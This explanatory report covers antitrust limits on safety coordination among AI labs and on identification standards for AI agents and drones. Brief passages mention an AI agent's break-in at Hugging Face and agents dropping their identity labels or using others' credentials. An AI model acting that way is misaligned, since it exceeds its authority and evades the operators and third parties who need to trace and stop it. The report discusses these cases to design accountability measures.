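Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", without deadlines or common risk limits. Shared alerts would help rivals working in the same setting. But Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so the Call does not commit Google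 or Meta to alert a hospital supplier.

### SAFA and the body it copies

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) was still a plan in early December 2026. No company had announced its launch, so accounts that treat it as a working body are premature. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

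The fullest description of the plan is a Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Report: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic move to set up an AI safety organisation, launching as early as the end of this year") (李, 2026). SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, and members disagreed about how to divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which already runs some tests.

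SAFA's founders modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body that gets most of its funding from member fees, but federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. It can fine members, suspend them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. It approves or rejects most of FINRA's rule changes, hears appeals against its penalties and can revoke its registration.

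Under the current plan, SAFA membership would be voluntary and no public regulator would oversee it. The labs wanted federal oversight at first, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a firm that broke its rules, and a firm that disliked an expensive rule could leave.

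The lack of a regulator also matters in court, because a self-regulatory organisation with no agency like the SEC above it could not count on protection from antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private wires to a Dallas securities dealer without giving the dealer a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's duty to regulate itself did not excuse this, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange's fixed commission rates stand because the SEC did supervise them.

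### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. The government can prosecute violations as crimes, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

A plaintiff first has to show an agreement. A firm that decides alone to delay a model has not made one, even if its rivals later do the same. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, each company may pace its own models, but a coordinated slowdown raises greater concern.

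In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made an agreement that violates the Sherman Act. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they built the case almost entirely from public statements. They treat Dario Amodei's September essay as an offer and Sam Altman's reply as an acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs present as proof that the firms knew the antitrust risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It is debatable whether supportive public statements amount to an agreement.

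Firms in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will hold back, but if they give each other that assurance, they may be making an agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers.

If there is an agreement, the court decides which standard to apply. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts accept no justification for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide customers, with no larger joint project. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff shows harm to competition, the defendants answer with a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive rule would have achieved the same benefit. A restriction that would be illegal by itself can survive if it is *ancillary*, meaning subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it.

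Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than engineers might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its engineers from competitive bidding, claiming that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, because Congress had already settled that question. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case to argue that agencies should not weigh safety benefits against lost competition.

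Rival operators therefore do better to defend a safety rule by showing how it helps competition. If an agreed distance between drones lets two firms fly near a hospital where only one could safely fly before, customers have more choice, and a court can weigh that benefit.

### Why a release threshold is riskier than a message format

Suppose three labs plan to release new models in March, April and May. If the first lab applies its own safety threshold and waits until June, customers can still buy a rival's new model from April. If all three adopt a shared threshold that none can meet before June, customers get no new model until then, which looks to them like a cartel cutting output.

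Setting the threshold creates more problems. The labs have to discuss what their unreleased models can do and when they will be ready, which competitors normally keep from each other. They can also choose a threshold that harms other developers. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, argues that a lab that helps write a threshold gains influence over whether and when a rival's model meets it.

With a shared message format, each drone firm still decides how many drones to fly, where to fly them and what to charge. But a format can be abused, for example by requiring a part that only one member makes. Safety standards have been abused before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted by a margin of four to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. The Supreme Court held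 that antitrust immunity did not protect the steel conduit makers.

### The missing American guidelines

In the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, in effect from 2000 to 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accepted that competitors sometimes need to work together and set out two "safety zones". The agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, or a joint research project if at least three other independent firms had the means and the incentive to do comparable research. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se.

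If robotaxis counted as a market of their own, members running 70% of a city's robotaxis would have been far outside the 20% zone. That alone would not have made their agreement illegal, but the agencies would have examined it in detail.

The two agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They opened a joint inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, and comments closed in May. The International Center for Law and Economics proposed a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations. By contrast, the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. They also opposed treating information-sharing as automatically safe because it passes through an intermediary or uses old data. The agencies had not issued a replacement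 by early December 2026.

Firms can still ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The department has revived the business review letters it uses to answer such requests, as Phelan, Folio and Worth (2026) note in *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return*. Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, has promised a meeting to any frontier lab that asks. The agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information also remains useful because it treats exchanging technical data about threats as unlikely to raise concerns, provided the firms leave out prices, costs, output and business plans. According to Mondaq, such guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement. Courts may find it persuasive, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue.

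A statute could give firms more protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, firms that notify the government of a joint research venture are judged under the rule of reason and normally face actual rather than triple damages. Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004, but not to the companies that participate in them. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the end of November.

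The carve-out would not cover a joint slowdown, which the labs' leaders had been discussing. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes Amodei as requesting a waiver to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson compared such requests to "moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, and one noted that industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

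### Europe's conditions for a standard

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition. It exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict firms no more than necessary and leave real competition in the market.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more useful on standard-setting than anything now in force in the United States. Under the guidelines, a standard-setting agreement normally falls outside the EU ban on anticompetitive agreements if anyone may take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

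The condition that compliance be voluntary suits safety rules poorly. A message format can be voluntary because firms want to use it, but a minimum distance between drones does little good if a firm may ignore it. A compulsory standard can still be legal, but those who set it lose the shortcut and have to defend its effects on competition.

The guidelines also treat it as a serious restriction when a manufacturers' association sets a standard and presses others not to sell products that fail to meet it. A body like SAFA would come close to this if its members urged customers to refuse uncertified models. European regulators may not be sympathetic. A September Law360 report is titled *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

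### Sorting a sample agreement

In this example, the robotaxi, drone and hospital-software firms in one city draft a single agreement. The risk ratings below are a judgment based on American law, not legal advice, and a court would look at the details.

| Item | Risk | Reason | How to lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common format for position and identity messages | Low | Each firm still chooses what to sell, where and at what price | Let non-members use it |
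| One meaning for "authorised" | Low | It helps rival products work together | Let hospitals and non-members comment |
| Contact line | Low | Firms need exchange no commercial information | Keep calls to the incident |
| Technical signatures of an attack | Low | The 2014 statement covers similar exchanges | Remove customers' names |
| Near-miss logs | Medium | Routes and trip counts reveal a rival's business | Send them to a neutral party that passes on only safety findings |
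| Minimum gap between cars | Medium | It slows every member's service | Base it on stopping distance and apply it only between different firms' cars |
| Certificate that hospitals will demand | Medium | It can shut out a firm that fails to get one | Open the test to all, at cost, with an appeal |
| Expulsion for breaking the rules | Medium | It can cut a rival off from data it needs | Give notice, a hearing and an outside appeal |
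| Shared release threshold | High | It delays several rivals' products at once | Let each firm set its own, or ask government to set one |
| Cap on fleet size | High | It limits output | Leave it to the city |
| Separate districts for each fleet | High | It divides the market | Leave it to the city |

The simplest way to keep two fleets from blocking each other's streets would be for one to serve the north of the city and the other the south. But an agreement between the companies to do this would be a clear case of competitors dividing customers, and a court might refuse to hear any safety argument for it. A city government, however, could impose the same division.

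The choice of forum also limits how an agreement can punish cheating. Expelling a member may be enough to make a breach unprofitable, but if the member can't operate without the shared data, expulsion starts to look like a boycott by its competitors. The New York Stock Exchange lost *Silver* over an unexplained cut-off of this kind.

Most of the low-risk items are coordination rules. The rules that firms are tempted to break are often burdensome because they limit competition, so the rules that most need enforcement tend to be the ones competitors are least free to enforce among themselves.

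That suggests splitting the agreement between forums. Operators can already set up contact lines through bilateral contracts. Message formats and shared definitions belong in an open standards body. Gaps, certificates and expulsions need a self-regulatory organisation overseen by a public regulator, and release thresholds, caps and districts should go to government.

### Who should write the rules

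The three labs behind SAFA base their case on speed and expertise. After Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the plan for a joint public-private body, the White House told the labs to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李. Demis Hassabis, who proposed the FINRA model in July, wrote that testing would need substantial money, mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for computing power (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Lehane has pointed to airlines as a precedent for competitors helping each other on safety (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Airlines are a good precedent for sharing incident data, but they also answer to public regulators.

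Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang similarly calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. This approach keeps a committee of rivals from delaying a product and keeps a firm from hiding behind an industry standard. It works less well when harm comes from how two firms' products interact, as in the infusion-pump case, where neither product is obviously to blame. Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord, but its controls apply inside each company, so it is mostly compatible with Meta's position.

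The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. The aicentral article adds that a court could rule against the labs even if their safety motive were sincere, because it would look at the effects on competition. It also reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic. SAFA's plans give the critics some support, because the working group expected to leave Meta and many makers of open models, which anyone can download, out of the first round of evaluations. Those developers could still face its standards later, perhaps without having helped to write them. The cartel charge is much stronger against a shared release threshold than against a message format.

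The case for public rules is that only government can bind unwilling firms. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in. Most of that bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The labs' leaders don't reject this route, and on 30 November Amodei called for the government to have power to halt development temporarily (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*).

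A law would also remove much of the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute is not an agreement with rivals. The *Buist* plaintiffs stress that no agency compelled the conduct they object to. A legislature is unlikely to decide which robotaxi should back up, but it can require firms to follow a standard that an open body has written.

Rivals can even lobby for such a law together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid this, even when they want the law in order to hurt their competitors. In *Allied Tube* the Court refused to extend that protection to the steel producers' campaign inside a private standards association. Labs that want a common release threshold therefore face less antitrust risk if they propose it to Congress than if they adopt it through SAFA.

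## Rules for identifying systems and their operators

A common format for identity messages carries little antitrust risk, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is already writing one for software agents. Before rivals adopt a format, they have to decide what the message should tell whoever receives it. Suppose a hospital's network staff find an unfamiliar agent scanning their systems at 2 a.m. They need to know:

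- which system it is
- who answers for what it does
- on whose authority it is acting
- how to reach its operator at that hour

Software comes in copies, so there can be several answers to the question of which system is involved. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of two agents started from the same release. They share a model hash, a short fingerprint computed from the numbers the model learned in training, so the hash identifies the group but not the individual agent. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each *instance*, such as a single chat session. They compare it with aviation, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. The hospital's staff would use the instance to get the agent stopped and the version to check whether the same software is running elsewhere on their network.

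*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its operator. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that the law must connect each AI's actions to the humans most able to control them. During an overnight incident, that is the operator, who can switch the agent off, so a short identifier should lead to the operator first.

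Identifying an agent is separate from confirming its authority. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request is little help in deciding whether to grant it. A service can also confirm an agent's authority without learning the name of the person who granted that authority.

### One signed request, step by step

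Many agents that identify themselves do so by sending a name, or by using internet addresses that the operator has published. Anyone can copy a name, and cloud companies rent out the same addresses to many customers. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is drafting a protocol that uses digital signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version, which is still a draft. If a medical supplier's agent asks a hospital's web server for a stock list, the protocol works like this:

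1. The supplier creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, in a directory at a fixed address on its own web domain.
2. The agent's software writes the request and signs parts of it with the private key. These parts must include the address of the hospital's server and the address of the supplier's directory, along with the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
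3. The hospital's server reads the directory address in the request and fetches the public keys from it, unless it already holds a recent copy. Until the server has linked the key to that address, the address is only a claim.
4. The server checks the signature. The result is "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". The last covers cases where the server could not get enough information, for example because the directory was offline.
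5. If a thief steals the private key, the supplier removes the matching public key from its directory and publishes a new one. Each server stops accepting the old key when it next refreshes its copy.

The fifth step is the weakest. The draft defines no way to revoke a key, and the supplier cannot warn servers that hold an old copy. In the draft's example, a server may keep its copy for 86,400 seconds, so a thief could keep signing as the supplier for a day after the supplier removed the key. That is too long for anything that can deliver a drug, though it may be tolerable for a web shop. Members of a safety agreement could set the limit at a few minutes, but servers would then have to fetch new copies much more often.

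If a signature covers only the server's address, anyone who captures the request can reuse the signature for any other request to that server until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The draft also lets agents sign other parts of the request, including the page requested and a digest of the message body, but leaves this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A dose order is sent in the message body, so an agreement covering hospital devices should require agents to sign these parts too.

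A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the message. It is not evidence that the operator is honest or that the request is authorised. It also doesn't show that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a simple scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity. Whether a model is involved hardly matters for accountability, because the operator is responsible for a script too.

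### Credentials that carry authority

A delegated credential is a signed statement, or token, in which a person or organisation authorises an agent to do specified things for a limited time. Suppose a hospital lets a prescribing agent send orders to the infusion pumps on ward 4 until 6 p.m. The hospital's authorisation server issues a token containing the agent's identifier, the permitted action, the pumps concerned and the expiry time. Each pump checks the signature and then every field, and it rejects an order that arrives at 7 p.m. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second agent's token should carry fewer rights than the first agent's.

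Many people give the agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern that destroys accountability, because the records no longer separate what the person did from what the agent did. A *bearer token* also carries a risk, because it works for anyone who presents it, including a thief who has copied it. Tying the token to a private key that the agent holds prevents this, since a copied token is useless without the key. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting one application act in another on a user's behalf, has an extension for this.

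Meunier and Major leave delegation to other documents. When an agent works through another firm's remote browser, both can sign the request, but the browser's signature shows only that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, not that the agent's owner gave the browser permission. A separate proposal that Pauly (2026) put to an IETF working group in February lists delegation tokens as one of four ways to distribute keys. Competing agent protocols may handle delegation differently.

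A token alone would not have prevented the overdose in the infusion-pump example. The pump would have verified the token correctly and still misread "authorised", so the two firms have to agree on separate values for an automatic check and a doctor's signature.

### What NIST has produced since February

According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the agency's CAISI launched the initiative on 17 February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity.

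| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Deadline for comments on the security of agents |
| 2 April | Deadline for comments on a concept paper about agent identity, which drew more than 600 responses |
| April | Scheduled listening sessions on obstacles to adoption in finance, health care and education |
| 27 August | Post on bad habits such as shared passwords |
| 27 October | Ten design principles ("tenets") for agent identity systems |
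| No date given | Practice guide with example implementations |

The most substantial result so far is the set of tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these tenets, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and investigators should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Humans should be involved when the stakes rise, and the agent should leave a record of its actions that it cannot alter.

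NIST accepts that existing standards and technology do not yet meet every tenet. None of this binds developers, and a firm could claim to follow the tenets without giving rivals a way to check. The tenets are still a useful checklist for drafters, particularly the requirement that access be revocable, which the Web Bot Auth draft does not yet satisfy. The US official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies also had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

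### How many agents identify themselves

Few deployed agents identify themselves in a way that outsiders can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented habit of disclosing that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable name and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
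| Present themselves as something like the Chrome browser, from home or local addresses | 6 |
| Sign their requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents, so some agents may identify themselves even though their developers don't advertise it. Google has since begun signing some requests from some of its agents, but it tells websites to keep relying on older checks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. Meta's Muse, a personal agent that browses from the cloud, began signing around 12 October, but few of its requests carry a signature yet, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*.

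Websites are poorly equipped to tell agents apart without signatures. DataDome, which sells bot detection and so gains from alarming results, sent ten kinds of simulated bot to popular websites. Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites detected none of the bots and 2.4% stopped or challenged all ten.

Companies have a reason not to identify their web agents, because sites can block agents that identify themselves. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant. Flanagan adds that agents threaten some sites' income when they compare prices and buy without seeing advertisements. Identification on the web therefore resembles the wide-gap rule for cars, where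 a firm that obeys alone is at a disadvantage.

The incentives for identification are better in many safety-critical settings. A hospital does not use its pumps to show advertisements, and it wants to accept any order it can check. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues note that parties who expect to deal only with agents can demand an identifier before interacting, while those who also serve other visitors will find this harder. A hospital can therefore refuse every unsigned order at a pump's software interface, but it could not practically turn away every unsigned visitor to its public website.

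### Beacons and coded questions

Drones and ships broadcast their identity to anyone listening. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires Remote ID on most drones that owners have to register, and has enforced the rule since March 2024. A drone with built-in Remote ID sends a radio signal, which ordinary phones can often receive, with its serial number or a temporary session number, its position and speed, and the position of the pilot's controller. A bystander sees the number but not the owner's name. The FAA can match the number to its register and tell the police.

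The Automatic Identification System (AIS) does a similar job at sea. International rules require it on passenger ships and on other ships of 300 gross tons or more that sail internationally. A large ship under way sends its identification number, position, course and speed every few seconds, and its name and destination less often. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) recommends AIS as a model for making AI agents visible.

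AIS also shows the danger of leaving identification messages unsigned, because receivers accept whatever arrives. In June 2021, false AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing to within about two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed that both ships stayed in port at Odesa. A rival's navigation software that relied on those tracks would have steered around ships that were not there, and a nervous commander might have reacted more dangerously. Remote ID has the same weakness because the FAA does not require drones to sign their messages.

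Military aircraft use a system called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which an aircraft or ground station sends a radio query and a transponder on the other aircraft replies automatically. In the encrypted modes, only a transponder loaded with the current key can produce the right reply, and the reply depends on the query, so an enemy can't pass as a friend by replaying an old recording. Despite its name, IFF can identify only friends, because an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a neutral airliner or a friend with a broken transponder.

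| | Which system? | Who answers for it? | On whose authority? | How to reach the operator? | Hard to forge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | A service, not one agent | Whoever controls the web address | No answer | Only if the operator publishes a contact | Yes, while the key is secret |
| Remote ID | Serial or session number | Registered owner, through the FAA | No answer | Walk to the pilot's position | No |
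| AIS | Ship's name and number | Owner, through shipping registers | No answer | Call the ship by radio | No |
| Encrypted IFF | "Friend" only | The military that issued the keys | Implied by holding a key | Separate voice radio | Yes, while the key is secret |

None of the four gives a direct answer about authority, which is why agents that act for others need delegated credentials as well.

A signed web request acts as a beacon that is hard to forge. Under the draft, a website can also ask the sender to sign a number the website has just chosen. This turns the beacon into a coded question and prevents old signed messages from being reused. Coded questions work in fewer encounters, though, because both sides must belong to the scheme, while any listener can read a beacon.

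### What silence means

Suppose 2% of the craft in a shared setting are hostile. Hostile craft never answer a coded question, and friendly ones answer 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 craft, 200 are hostile and silent. Another 490 are friendly and silent, because 5% of 9,800 fail to answer. A silent craft is therefore hostile with probability 200/690, or 29%. If *h* is the hostile share and *r* the rate at which friends answer,

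P(hostile | silent) = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)).

At 99.5% reliability only 49 friends stay silent, and the probability rises to 200/249, or 80%.

| Friends answer | Silent craft is hostile, if 2% are hostile | Silent craft is hostile, if 0.1% are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 29% | 2% |
| 99% | 67% | 9% |
| 99.5% | 80% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 50% |

Most civilian settings probably belong in the right-hand column or below it. In those settings, a silent delivery drone is more likely to be broken than dangerous, even if the identification system is very reliable. On the open web, a missing signature is almost no evidence that an agent is hostile. If only one in 30 legitimate agents signed its requests and 2% of all agents were hostile, an unsigned agent would have a 2.1% chance of being hostile, barely above the 2% base rate. Meunier and Major likewise write that a missing signature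 gives a server no information about the sender.

Asking a craft to identify itself again helps much only if failures are independent. If each friendly craft has a 5% chance of failing each time, a second silence raises the probability that the craft is not friendly from 29% to 89%. If instead 4% of friendly craft have a dead transponder or the wrong code, and the remaining failures are momentary, a second silence raises it only to 34%, because those 4% fail every time.

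How sure an operator must be before attacking depends on the harm each mistake would do. If attacking a friend does *K* units of harm and leaving a hostile craft alone does *L*, an attack reduces expected harm only when the probability of hostility exceeds *K*/(*K* + *L*). With equal harms the threshold is 50%. If the friend is an air ambulance and the hostile craft is filming a warehouse, *K* may be nine times *L* or much more, so the threshold is at least 90%. Even at the 80% in the first example, an operator who attacked all 249 silent craft would destroy 49 friendly ones.

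Silence can justify minor steps that the operator can undo, such as asking again on another channel, keeping a greater distance, refusing a landing slot or a dose order, recording the encounter and calling the likely owner. Refusing a dose order can harm a patient who needs the drug, so a pump should alert a nurse whenever it refuses one. Silence alone should not justify destroying a craft, disabling it in flight or launching a counterattack on a network. Those actions need evidence from the craft's conduct that does not depend on the equipment that may have caused the silence.

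### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to the same operation, which enforced a no-fly zone to protect Kurdish civilians.

The fighter pilots sent coded questions in two IFF modes, one using simple codes from the operation's daily orders and one using encryption. The orders listed one simple code for outside the no-fly zone and another for inside it, but the Army crews had never learned that they should switch, so their transponders were set to the wrong code. The encrypted question brought a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. Investigators never established why.

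Voice radio might have exposed the mistake, but the helicopters were on the frequency for flights outside the zone and the fighters were on the one for flights inside. The fighters' radios also hopped between frequencies to resist jamming, in a mode the helicopters' radios could not follow. The F-15 pilots then flew past for a visual check and mistook the Black Hawks, which carried large external fuel tanks, for Iraqi Hind helicopters. Controllers aboard a radar plane had earlier tracked the Black Hawks as friendly but did not warn the pilots.

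The codes were one failure among several, and a correct visual check or one call from the controllers would have saved the helicopters. But the mismatched codes and radios explain why the Black Hawks seemed silent. Each extra check looked like independent evidence, yet the code and the radio both failed because the Air Force and the Army had prepared for the flight separately.

The two services had a common commander who could have ordered them to use the same settings. Rival developers do not, so their agreement has to require the same settings. It should name one body that issues codes and channels, and each member should confirm that it has loaded them. Members should also test identification between firms, with both firms' equipment, before they rely on it. A drone company might find that its craft answer its own ground stations 99.5% of the time and a competitor's only 95%. In the first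 example above, a craft that did not answer would then have a 29% chance of being hostile, where the company had assumed 80%.

### Privacy, trade secrets and those who will not enrol

Identification also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan gives the examples of a person with a disability who uses an agent to navigate websites, a contractor looking for new work without telling current clients, and a patient managing a medical condition. If their agents carry the same identifier everywhere, the sites they visit can pool data about them. The Web Bot Auth draft discourages keys that belong to a specific person and advises against long-lived identifiers unless strictly necessary. Remote ID met a similar objection because it reveals where the pilot is standing. A drone user challenged it as an unreasonable search, but a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in *Brennan v.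 Dickson* (2022).

Companies worry that a competitor with a few cheap receivers could log every delivery drone in a city and work out a rival's routes, volumes and perhaps its customers. Antitrust lawyers would not want competitors to have that information either. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

Each drone could broadcast a pseudonymous number that changes with every flight, while a neutral registry keeps the list that matches numbers to operators. The registry would open an entry only for a stated cause, such as a collision, a near miss or a network intrusion, and only after receiving logs that support the report. Remote ID's session numbers follow this pattern, with the FAA as the registry. The registry should also be able to relay urgent calls without identifying either party, so that a hospital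 can get an agent stopped before questions of disclosure are settled. Operators should later learn who asked about them, to deter competitors from inventing near misses to get data. Rivals could still guess who owns a drone if it takes off from the same warehouse every morning.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a fully anonymous system in which a website can separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit the amount, without tying a request to a specific sender. This suits a news site trying to limit its load, but it suits shared airspace badly, because after a crash nobody could find out whose drone it was.

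The last objection is that malicious actors will not enrol. Meunier and Major accept this, and write that their protocol is for honest clients that want to be recognised. Enrolment still makes malicious craft easier to find, because fewer innocent craft stay silent. In the example with 2% hostile craft, a silent craft has a 4% chance of being hostile if half of the friendly craft answer, and a 29% chance if 95% do. If attackers stole identities and half of the hostile craft could answer correctly, the 29% would fall to 17%.

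Honest operators whose agents misbehave are also a problem for AI developers, and a more common one than malicious operators. An honest operator will enrol, but its agent may drop its label or use somebody else's credentials. Operators should therefore put identifiers on the things their agents pass through and cannot alter, such as outgoing network connections, cloud accounts, and servers like the one whose name helped in the Hugging Face case. They should register those identifiers with the same neutral body.

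## Automatic rules for keeping systems out of each other's way

Two drones that have identified themselves correctly can still fly into each other. Aviation guards against this in two layers. In *strategic deconfliction*, operators compare plans before take-off and change any that clash. *Tactical avoidance* covers the last seconds before a collision, when operators have no time to coordinate and each craft has to react by itself. Planning only helps while craft stick to their plans, so a setting where a collision could kill someone needs both layers.

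### Filing a drone flight

Competing drone firms in the United States already plan around one another under a common standard, ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). ASTM is a standards body, and the industry usually calls the document by its number, F3548. Each operator works through a *service supplier*, software that files flight plans and exchanges them with other suppliers. A firm can build its own, as Alphabet's delivery company Wing did, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA “authorises UTM-based multi-operator BVLOS flights in Dallas ahead of schedule”*. Planning a flight takes six steps:

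1. The operator describes the flight as a chain of blocks. Each block has a boundary on the map, a lowest and a highest altitude, and a start and end time. ASTM wants blocks no bigger than safety requires, since oversized ones waste airspace.
2. The supplier checks a shared directory for other suppliers with plans in the area. The directory holds only an approximate location for each plan and the contact details of the supplier responsible for it.
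3. The supplier asks those suppliers for the nearby plans. Firms with nothing in the area don't have to share anything.
4. The supplier compares the blocks. Two flights conflict if a block from each shares any point in space and the times overlap.
5. If there is no conflict, the supplier registers the flight in the directory, along with a code for the latest version of each nearby plan. If a rival has filed or changed a plan in the meantime, one of the codes will be missing or out of date. The directory then rejects the entry, and the supplier has to go back to step 2.
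6. The supplier checks again just before take-off and marks the flight as active.

Without the codes in step 5, two firms could each find the same airspace empty and then both file flights there. InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, which documents an open-source version of the directory, explains that this version neither stores nor processes flight details.

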